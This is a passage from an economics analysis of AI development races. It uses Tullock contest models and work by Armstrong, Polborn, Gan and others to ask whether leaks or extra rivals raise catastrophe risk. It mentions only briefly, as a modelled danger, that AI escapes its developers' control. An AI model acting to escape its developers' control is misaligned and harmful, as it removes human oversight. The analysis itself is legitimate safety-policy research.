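Timing would also help tell the effects of a leak apart. After a one-off theft, a follower's capability should jump, and its lag should then grow again as the stolen model ages. The lag of open-weight models has stayed at a few months, which fits cheaper effort or continuous copying better, though it also fits followers that do good research of their own. Cutting off access would separate these explanations. If a leader closed the accounts used for distillation, a follower that depended on them should fall behind comparable developers within a release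 or two, while one that had learned a cheaper method would not. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's newest model shows that it wanted continued access, but not how much it would have lost without it. A smaller prize would show up in the leaders' prices and profit margins, even if the follower's models got no better.

Laboratory evidence suggests caution about the head-start case. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired subjects in a patent race and varied who started ahead and how far both were from the target. Average effort was highest when the two were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. A leak that let a follower catch up might therefore make both sides work harder, even if it came as a stock of finished knowledge. The raffle model doesn't include this effect because its contestants choose their effort only once. In a race,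 a stolen stock of knowledge also changes the thief's position, which changes the value of the next step.

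## Theory: spending wasted versus harm done

A theft that gives the laggard a head start of 10 units slightly lowers total spending in the raffle but raises total effective effort. If effort has no effect outside the contest, society gains slightly, because the prize is fixed and spending only uses up part of it, as *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) notes. The dissipation share then measures the loss exactly, but it is a poor measure when effort pays somebody, creates something useful or puts people in danger.

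### Effort that benefits somebody

Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, points out that the ticket money in Tullock's lottery example is a transfer, because the lottery keeps it. Campaign contributions are also transfers, and *Extractive contest design* (2020) treats them as income to the politician.

Effort can also benefit others. Chung's examples include lawyers whose arguments help a court reach the right decision, and airlines that competed through lavish service when regulators fixed their fares. Suppose each dollar of spending brings other people $b$ dollars of benefit. The loss is $(1-b)X$, where $X$ is total spending. It equals $X$ if the spending benefits nobody else ($b=0$), zero if the spending is a pure transfer ($b=1$), and is negative if $b$ is above 1.

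The size of $b$ can determine whether competition is beneficial. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) reworks an earlier model of scientists applying for funding so that they recoup some of their effort, because writing an application is partly research. In that version, more competition raises the value produced per award unless they recoup very little.

Chung studies a prize that grows with the contestants' total effort. In his example, scaled here to dollars, total spending of $z$ creates a prize of $20\sqrt{z}$. Society does best at $z = 100$, where the prize is 200 and the surplus is 100. In a plain raffle ($r = 1$), contestants spend more than that:

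| Contestants | Total spending | Prize | Surplus | Dissipation share | Share of the best surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 75 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 278 | 333 | 56 | 83% | 44% |
| 10 | 361 | 380 | 19 | 95% | 81% |

A lone contestant has a dissipation share of 50 percent even though its effort is socially optimal. Chung therefore proposes measuring waste by the last column, which gives the same result as the usual measure when the prize is fixed.

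He proves that this overspending happens in a raffle with any number of rivals, as long as returns to total effort diminish. In effect, each contestant wins a share of the surplus. At the best total, a little more effort leaves the surplus almost unchanged but gives the contestant a larger share of it, so everyone spends more. If effort has little influence on who wins, contestants can spend too little instead. In the example, contestants with a decisiveness $r$ of 0.5 spend exactly 100 dollars in total, however many there are. At $r = 0.25$, the total falls short, at about 56 dollars for two contestants and 44 for three.

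Chung's theorem counts only the value that ends up in the prize. As he notes, innovators usually capture only part of what their work is worth. If the public also gained as much as the winner, the best total spending in the example would be 400 dollars, and even ten contestants would spend less than that.

### Counting the danger

Suppose now that effort can cause a disaster. With catastrophe probability $P$ and damage $D$, the expected loss to society is

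$$L = (1-b)\,X + P\,D$$

Take the usual prize of 100 dollars, equal contestants with a unit cost of 1, and no outside benefits. A disaster costs outsiders 10,000 dollars, and its probability rises with total effective effort $Y$:

$$P = 1 - e^{-0.001\,Y}$$

When a third contestant joins two, waste rises from 50 dollars to 66.7, and expected damage rises from 488 to 645. The dissipation share includes the extra 16.7 dollars of waste but not the extra 157 dollars of expected damage. The third contestant's entry would leave society better off only if each extra dollar of effort gave other people more than about 10.40 dollars of benefit.

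Waste and expected damage can also move in opposite directions. When an entrant with a unit cost of 0.2 joins two equal leaders, waste falls from $50 to $31.4, but expected damage rises from $488 to $869 because total effective effort rises.

The formula treats a 5 percent chance of losing 10,000 dollars as equal to a certain loss of 500. Many people would reject this equivalence for a disaster from which nobody recovers, and for them $P$ matters more than the sum.

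### When only the largest effort matters

The rule above adds up everybody's effort. But Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good sometimes depends only on the smallest contribution, and sometimes only on the largest. The same is true of a public danger.

The source of the danger determines whether the risk depends on total effort or on the largest single effort. Suppose each project could independently cause an accident, and avoids one with probability $e^{-hy}$ after $y$ units of effort, where $h$ is the danger per unit. The probability that they all avoid one is the product, $e^{-hY}$, which depends on total effort $Y$. Suppose instead that an accident happens when any project's effort reaches an unknown threshold, which is the same for all of them. Then the risk depends only on the largest effort, and the other projects add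 nothing to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes the second kind of danger for firms developing a risky technology.

Let the probability be $1 - e^{-0.002x}$, where $x$ is the largest single effort. The rate is doubled so that two contestants face the same 4.9 percent probability under either rule.

| Equal contestants | Waste | Largest effort | $P$, total rule | $P$, largest rule | Loss, total rule | Loss, largest rule |
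|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 538 | 538 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 6.4% | 4.3% | 712 | 501 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 | 7.7% | 3.1% | 849 | 395 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 8.6% | 1.8% | 951 | 268 |

Under the largest-effort rule, adding a third contestant makes the race safer because each contestant puts in slightly less effort. But it also adds 16.7 dollars of waste, so society gains only if a disaster would cost more than about 3,100 dollars.

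This depends heavily on the contestants being equal. If the entrant's unit cost is below about 0.93, it makes more effort than either leader did before, and the danger rises. At a unit cost of 0.4, it makes 55.6 units and the probability more than doubles, to 10.5 percent. A weak entrant can also raise the danger by leading a favourite to make more effort. A contestant with a unit cost of 1 makes 18.75 units of effort against one rival with a unit cost of 3, and 20.4 against two such rivals.

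### When only the winner's care matters

Some dangers arise only when someone uses the prize. For example, a race for a new drug may be harmless until the winner sells it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compare this case with one in which every contestant may cause a disaster.

Suppose two careful leaders would each cause a disaster 2 percent of the time, and a careless entrant with a unit cost of 1.5 would do so 20 percent of the time. The entrant wins one contest in seven. If every contestant can cause a disaster, entry raises the probability of one from about 4 percent to 23 percent. If only the winner can, the probability rises from 2 percent to 4.6 percent.

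In the winner-only case, the number of contestants has no direct effect on the risk of disaster if all are equally careful. If each has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster upon winning, the total risk is 5 percent with two contestants or ten. An entrant more careful than the leaders lowers the risk by sometimes winning in their place. The risk depends on who wins and on whether competition makes the contestants less careful.

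### Which part of the damage contestants count

In the examples with 10,000 dollars of damage, the harm falls entirely on outsiders and the winner keeps its prize. The harm doesn't change any contestant's payoff, so a contestant spends the same amount as it would if effort were harmless, unless it cares about outsiders.

A disaster that destroys the prize is different. Let each contestant also lose $d$ dollars of its own in a disaster, whether or not it would have won. With a unit cost of 1 and danger rising with total effort at the rate $h$, the payoff has the same form as in Jensen and colleagues' model:

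$$\pi_i = e^{-hY}\,V p_i - \left(1-e^{-hY}\right)d - y_i$$

At a best reply, one more unit of effort brings in just what it costs:

$$e^{-hY}\left[\frac{V(1-p_i)}{Y} - h\,V p_i - h\,d\right] = 1$$

The first term in the brackets is the usual gain from a better chance of winning. The other two are the contestant's own expected prize and its own losses, which its effort puts at risk. The rivals' expected prizes do not appear, and neither does the 10,000 dollars. With $h = 0.001$:

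| What a disaster costs each contestant | Total effort, two contestants | $P$ | Total effort, three contestants | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 4.9% | 66.7 | 6.4% |
| Its chance of the prize | 45.6 | 4.5% | 60.8 | 5.9% |
| That, and another 1,000 dollars | 24.1 | 2.4% | 32.3 | 3.2% |

The risk of losing the prize restrains the contestants only slightly. With two contestants, an extra unit of effort causes outsiders about $9.55 in expected damage, but the contestant making it takes only about 5 cents into account. A trailing contestant with a 7 percent chance of winning takes less than one cent into account, so the weakest contestant has the least reason to hold back.

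Self-interest does little to restrain firms unless the stakes are large. In *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster permanently ends every firm's profits, including those from technology it already has. When the risk is high enough relative to the gain from continuing, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also count only the firms' lost profits. They note that firms would restrain themselves more easily if they also counted some of the harm to society.

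Making contestants bear the damage helps, but a new rival can undo part of the benefit. Suppose the contestants share the whole 10,000 dollars of damage equally. Two of them then make only about 8 units of effort, because each has 5,000 dollars to lose. Three make about 15, because each has only 3,333 dollars to lose. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for the danger that a lab creates but does not bear. An agreement among all the labs would remove this externality, but Gan's coordinated benchmark leaves out losses to everybody else, so it is the best outcome for the labs and not necessarily for the public.

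### Speed and skimped safety

So far, the danger has come from effort itself. In a technology race, contestants can add to the danger by moving faster or by spending less on safety, and they can do either without the other.

Gan holds the share of computing power that labs devote to safety fixed, so all the extra danger in a race comes from speed. Training each stronger model is risky because nobody yet knows its properties, and having a capable model in use adds risk every month. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each step but also means more months at each level of capability, so it helps only if they learn enough to outweigh the longer exposure. If researchers learn nothing from safety work, a slower race is more dangerous in Gan's calibration.

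The two models by Fudenberg and Koh differ in when the danger ends. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when the firms stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it lasts as long as the most advanced firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, so if the firms pause, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

Jensen and colleagues instead let each contestant divide its computing power between performance and safety. Better performance may also make a system harder to keep safe, and an exponent $\theta$ sets how much harder. In one of their examples, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Suppose a contestant has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and doubles its spending on both. The contest uses up twice the resources whatever the value of $\theta$, but the chance of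 disaster falls to about 4.2 percent if $\theta$ is 0.5, stays at 5 percent if $\theta$ is 1, and rises to about 5.9 percent if $\theta$ is 1.5.

A contestant can also become more dangerous without spending more. For example, a contestant that spends 20 dollars on performance and 5 on safety can move the 5 to performance, and its total spending stays at 25 dollars. Its rivals may respond by doing the same.

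Adding a contestant changes how much each one gains from being careful, and the size of the change depends on who can cause a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost each contestant its chance of the 100-dollar prize and another 1,000 dollars. If any contestant can cause one, reducing its own risk by one percentage point is worth about 10.50 dollars to each of two contestants and 10.30 to each of three. If only the winner can cause one, a contestant's care matters only if it wins, so the same reduction is worth 5.50 dollars with two contestants and 3.67 with three. If effort stays the same, a third contestant therefore barely weakens the incentive to be careful in the first case and cuts it by a third in the second.

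## Models of AI races: does another rival raise the danger?

If only the winner can cause a disaster, a third contestant weakens everyone's incentive to be careful, at least while effort stays the same. But effort and care change together in a race, so several models of AI development let contestants choose how much risk to take in trying to win. Some predict that adding a rival raises the probability of catastrophe, and others predict that it lowers it. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes to test these predictions, so their reliability depends on the models' assumptions.

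### When skimping on safety wins the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the basic model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins for certain. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level.

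A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so $\mu$ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's skill, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$. At a best reply the gain equals the cost:

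$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,s\,e = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

(If this is above 1, the team takes full precautions.) Adding a team makes everyone less safe, because each team is then less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

Teams that know their own skill behave differently, because a strong team can afford to be careful. A team with skill $x$ chooses a safety level of $x/(en-e+1)$, again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by $e$. If it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by taking larger risks and overtaking it. The formulas in the report give these catastrophe probabilities at $e = 1$:

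| Range of skill $\mu$ | What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's skill | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | Their own | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Their own | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Everyone's | 9.7% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At $e = 1$, five teams are safer than two when $\mu$ is above about 7.3. But the race is already fairly safe at that level, so the extra teams prevent little harm.

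The table also shows that with two teams and $\mu = 10$, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1.3 to 9.7 percent when the teams learn each other's skill, even though neither becomes stronger. A leak that reveals only how far along a rival is could therefore raise the danger by itself.

When skill is public, the effect of a leak depends on which team it helps. Suppose three teams have skills of 8, 5 and 2, and $e = 1$. The leader is 3 points ahead, so it takes full precautions, and it still does so if a leak raises the weakest team from 2 to 4.5. But if a leak raises the runner-up from 5 to 7.6, the lead shrinks to 0.4 and the leader cuts its safety to 0.4. The probability of catastrophe then rises from zero to 60 percent, even though the same team wins and there are still three teams.

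Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust to reduce enmity and encouraging groups to merge. When nobody knows anyone's skill and $\mu = 1$, halving the enmity $e$ makes a two-team race completely safe, but with five teams it only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 60 percent.

### When the most reckless contestant sets the danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses Tullock's success function and finds that the race is most dangerous with two rivals and becomes safer as more join. Its opening example is the early atomic bomb projects, when some physicists feared that an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Nobody knew whether a large enough explosion would do this.

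Each of $n$ contestants in his model chooses a level of recklessness $x$ at no direct cost, and $x$ is higher the fewer restrictions the contestant puts on its technology. A catastrophe happens if the largest $x$ reaches an unknown threshold, so the danger depends on the largest effort, as in *Racing to Ruin*. Otherwise, the contestants compete under Tullock's rule with decisiveness $r$, and their levels of $x$ serve as effective effort.

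A catastrophe is worth −1 to every contestant, winning is worth $v$, and losing is worth 0. In Polborn's example $v$ is 0.1, so a contestant will accept a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of catastrophe in return for a ten-point increase in the probability of winning.

In equilibrium everyone is equally reckless. A contestant that was more careful than the boldest could relax its restrictions to the same level, and it would win more often without adding any danger. So suppose that all of them choose the same $x$, and that the catastrophe probability $P$ is proportional to $x$. If one contestant raises its $x$ by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by $r(n-1)/n^2$ percentage points. The catastrophe probability rises by 1 percent of $P$, and a catastrophe costs the contestant 1 plus its expected prize of $v/n$. In the safest equilibrium the gain just equals the loss:

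$$(1-P)\,v\,\frac{r(n-1)}{n^2} = P\left(1+\frac{v}{n}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{P}{1-P} = r\,\frac{v\,(n-1)}{n\,(n+v)}$$

The fraction $(n-1)/n^2$, which also appears in the formula for spending among equal contestants in a plain raffle, falls from 0.25 for two contestants to 0.09 for ten. A small push by one of ten contestants hardly changes who wins, but as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", so the contestant still loses 1 in a catastrophe.

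With $v = 0.1$ and $r = 3$, the formula gives catastrophe probabilities of 6.7 percent for two contestants, 6.1 percent for three and 2.6 percent for ten. The figure for ten is too low, however, because the calculation rules out only small increases in recklessness. If all ten chose the level that gives 2.6 percent, one of them could double its $x$. Its chance of winning would rise from 10 to 47 percent, while the catastrophe probability would rise only from 2.6 to 5.2 percent, and the contestant would be better off. Checking increases of every size gives the following:

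| Contestants | $P$ if only small increases are ruled out | $P$ if all increases are ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

Two contestants are still the worst case, but the improvement from adding more is smaller than the formula suggests.

The result holds only if $v$ is at most 1. When a third contestant joins two others, each contestant's expected prize shrinks, so each has less to lose in a catastrophe. Each also gains less from pushing harder, but if $v$ is above 1, the first effect is larger and the contestants become more reckless.

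It also requires the newcomer's valuation to be no higher than the others'. Polborn proves that only the contestant with the highest valuation determines how reckless everybody is, because the rest match that contestant's recklessness. In the example, a third contestant with a valuation of 0.2 raises the catastrophe probability from 6.7 to 11.1 percent, and any valuation above about 0.11 raises it at least slightly. A leak to a rival that is slightly more willing to gamble would therefore cancel the benefit of having more contestants.

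Maximum recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium, whatever the number of contestants, because caution by one contestant does not lower the danger while the others are reckless. Polborn expects contestants to settle on the safest equilibrium, and notes that they would if they moved in turn. Settling on the safest equilibrium seems more plausible for two companies that watch each other closely than for ten. When $r$ is high enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, however small the prize.

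The contestants are also equally capable at any given level of recklessness, a strong assumption for a race with leaders and followers. Polborn considers a version in which raising $x$ costs money. Contestants who value the prize much less may then stay behind the most eager ones, and as long as they do, they add no danger of their own.

### When rivals divide a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down.

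If more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Each dollar or chip can go to either speed or safety, and fiercer competition leads firms to put more into speed. In Polborn's earlier model, recklessness uses no resources, so dividing an industry among more contestants takes none away from safety.

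Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. In a summary from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

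For example, suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it, a disaster costs each firm 500 dollars, and a safe win is worth 100 dollars. A firm's expected payoff from winning is 70 − 150 = −80 dollars, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But its expected payoff if a rival wins is −150 dollars. Winning is therefore worth 70 dollars more than losing, however much a disaster costs.

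*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI. The loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff no matter who deploys first, so it drops out of the comparison that determines when players deploy. In the model, a worse catastrophe therefore does not slow the race.

The cancellation holds only if a firm's own choice does not change the chance of a disaster. In the example, that chance might be 30 percent if two firms race but 20 percent if only one does. A firm that races and wins half the time then expects 35 − 150 = −115 dollars, while one that stays out expects −100, so staying out is better. The contestants in Polborn's model restrain themselves when a catastrophe would be severe, because each can raise the danger by moving ahead of the rest. The argument is therefore strongest for a contestant that believes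 its rivals will build the same dangerous system at the same time whatever it does.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms can put them into both speed and safety. Above it, the effect reverses. If a leak works like extra resources, by saving a rival some of the work, it could make AGI safer in a small industry and more dangerous in a crowded one.

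The results on numbers apply less directly to leaks. A new rival that enters because of a leak usually brings its own money and staff, which adds to the total rather than splitting the existing firms into smaller ones. The assumption of a fixed pool fits better if the scarce resource is advanced chips. If factories cannot make more for several years, a new rival's chips come out of somebody else's supply.

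The effect of another rival also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some environments, by offering a safer route to AGI and by leading private rivals to slow down.

### When speed itself is the danger

In Gan's model, labs spend a fixed 5 percent of their computing power on safety and choose how much of the rest to spend on research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. More research shortens this period, which gives safety researchers less time to learn.

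The labs compete for a commercial prize. A lab's chance of winning depends on how its arrival date compares with the others'. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out everything the labs would have earned.

Gan asks how much safety a lab must gain from one more month of delay before it will accept the delay, and calls this the racing hurdle. It has two parts. One is the ordinary cost of waiting, at a discount rate $\delta$ per month. The other is the chance of winning that a lab gives up by arriving later. With $n$ equal labs, the formula can be written as

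$$\text{hurdle} = n\left[\,\delta + \kappa\,\frac{v\,(n-1)}{n\,(n+v)}\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the head-start effect and $v$ is the prize divided by what a lab keeps even if it loses. The fraction inside the brackets is the same as in Polborn's formula. The sign changes because of the $n$ in front. Gan's baseline gives each lab $1/n$ of the industry's danger, so the more labs there are, the less of the danger a lab's own speed creates, and the more safety it demands before it will slow down.

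In the baseline, $\delta$ is 0.25 percent a month, $\kappa$ is 0.075 and $v$ is 3. The hurdle is measured as a cut in cumulative hazard, the monthly danger summed over the takeoff period.

| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Share of computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
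| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, with a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the count of three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chose $\kappa$ to match, so the row for three labs is an input and only the differences between rows are results.

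The size of those differences depends heavily on the inputs. If a full-speed race among three labs had a catastrophe probability of 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would lower that probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The model cannot reproduce the assumed race when the full-speed probability is below about 12 percent.

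The rows for four and five labs are also extreme because the labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research and 5 percent into safety, which leaves none to serve customers. Gan's labs can do this because their payoffs do not include revenue during the takeoff period. Real labs need that revenue, so a fourth rival would probably speed them up less than it does in the table.

#### If every lab brings its own danger

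The baseline assumes that three labs are together no more dangerous than two if all work at the same speed. This isolates the effect of competition on speed, but it unrealistically implies that each lab becomes safer when another opens. Gan's variant instead fixes the danger per lab, which seems the better assumption when a leak brings a rival into the race.

The $n$ in front of the brackets then becomes a constant 3. The hurdle is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Labs therefore move fastest when there are three and slow down slightly as more join.

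The total danger still rises. Each lab faces the same hurdle and works at the same speed whether there are two labs or five, so five labs produce two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. Interpolating between Gan's figures gives a catastrophe probability of roughly 56 percent with two labs and 87 percent with five. Gan finds that the total rises with every added lab from one to five, but does not prove that it must.

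The same model suggests that when a leak lets followers catch up, every lab has more reason to hurry, even though the number of labs has not changed. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of two others and wins 55 percent of the time. If copying shortens its lead to four months, it wins 40 percent of the time, and the benefit of each month it saves, measured by its chance of winning, rises by about 17 percent. For the two followers, that benefit rises by about 6 percent.

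#### If everybody publishes everything

Gan's result about open source seems at first to show that leaks make a race safer. If every lab published its findings at once, all labs would share one frontier, so none could get ahead and there would be no prize for speed. Each lab's research would move everyone's frontier, so each lab would also bear the full danger it added. The hurdle would fall to $\delta$, the labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, and the formula would no longer depend on the number of labs.

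This is the extreme case of the permanent leak, in which contestants copy all of one another's work instead of 20 percent.

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short, and each applies with more force to a leak.

- Real releases come with a delay, which gives the publishing lab a head start for that long. Stolen or copied work also arrives late, and the leader knows that its newest model is still ahead.
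- Labs keep some research private. The recipient of a leak has no obligation to publish anything, so it can add its own secret work to what it has copied and try to get ahead.
- Published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A leak may go to exactly such a rival.

The model also defines the danger as AI escaping its developers' control, so it leaves out the harm that other people could do with a copy of a capable AI system. The result therefore supports the claim that complete and mutual openness removes the reason to race. It provides little evidence about a partial, one-way leak, which leaves most of the contest in place and can make it closer.

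### When rivals can see and answer each other

Contestants in the models above choose once. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, so each can punish the other for racing. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. The outcome depends on three parameters: $\alpha$, how fast a firm's own capability raises its profit; $\beta$, how fast its rival's capability lowers it; and $g$, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

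In the simplest version, the danger is a constant rate $\lambda$ whenever the leader is above the threshold.

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, and they cannot keep to the safe pace.
- If $\lambda$ is between that and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

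With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to $g = 0.9$, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can pace themselves at much lower levels of danger.

Greater danger makes firms more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it has no effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can make itself safer by stopping if its rival also stops or is far enough behind.

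Information about rivals also makes pacing easier to sustain, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it increases the danger. If firms can hide new models for some time before deploying them, a cheating firm can build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. A leak that exposed a secret project early could therefore help two rivals restrain each other, although it makes the leader less careful in a race where everyone chooses once.

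A narrower gap between the leader and its rival can also reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down and lets its rival catch up gives up the profit from being ahead, and it gives up more when its lead is larger. At moderate levels of danger, a leader on the safety threshold will slow down if its lead is small and race on if it is large. In Gan's model, a smaller lead gave everyone more reason to hurry. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's leader can expect a rival that catches up to slow down with it.

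The model has only two firms, so it does not show what a third would do. The equilibria that sustain pacing require every firm to slow down once it has caught up. A newcomer that did not care about future profits, or did not believe in the danger, would have no reason to slow down, and its rivals would then have less reason to do so.

### Why the models disagree

Models that predict more danger from an extra rival usually assume that each contestant causes a smaller share of the danger, or that every contestant adds a danger of its own. Polborn's model has neither feature, because a contestant that moves ahead of the others causes all the extra danger.

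| Model | How the winner is decided | What creates the danger | Effect of another rival | Assumption behind the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, most cases | Highest score for skill minus safety | The winner's missing precautions | Raises it | A team that is less likely to win worries less about its own AI, or the leader has a closer runner-up |
| Armstrong and colleagues, skill matters a lot and is private | The same | The same | Lowers it | Only weak teams take risks, and they win less often in a larger field |
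| Polborn, prize valuation at most 1 | Tullock's rule | The most reckless contestant | Lowers it beyond two | Each push wins less, but a catastrophe costs as much as before, and the newcomer is no keener |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed improves the chance of being first | Too little spent on safety | Raises it | The firms share a fixed pool of resources |
| Gan, baseline | Arrival dates | Speed | Raises it | Each lab causes a smaller part of the danger |
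| Gan, danger fixed per lab | Arrival dates | Speed, added up over labs | Raises it for one to five labs | Each lab brings a new source of danger, even if all slow down a little |
| Gan, ideal open source | Equal chances for all | Speed of the shared frontier | None | Nobody can get ahead |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No single winner; profit depends on relative capability | The leader's distance above the safety threshold | Not modelled | There are always two firms |
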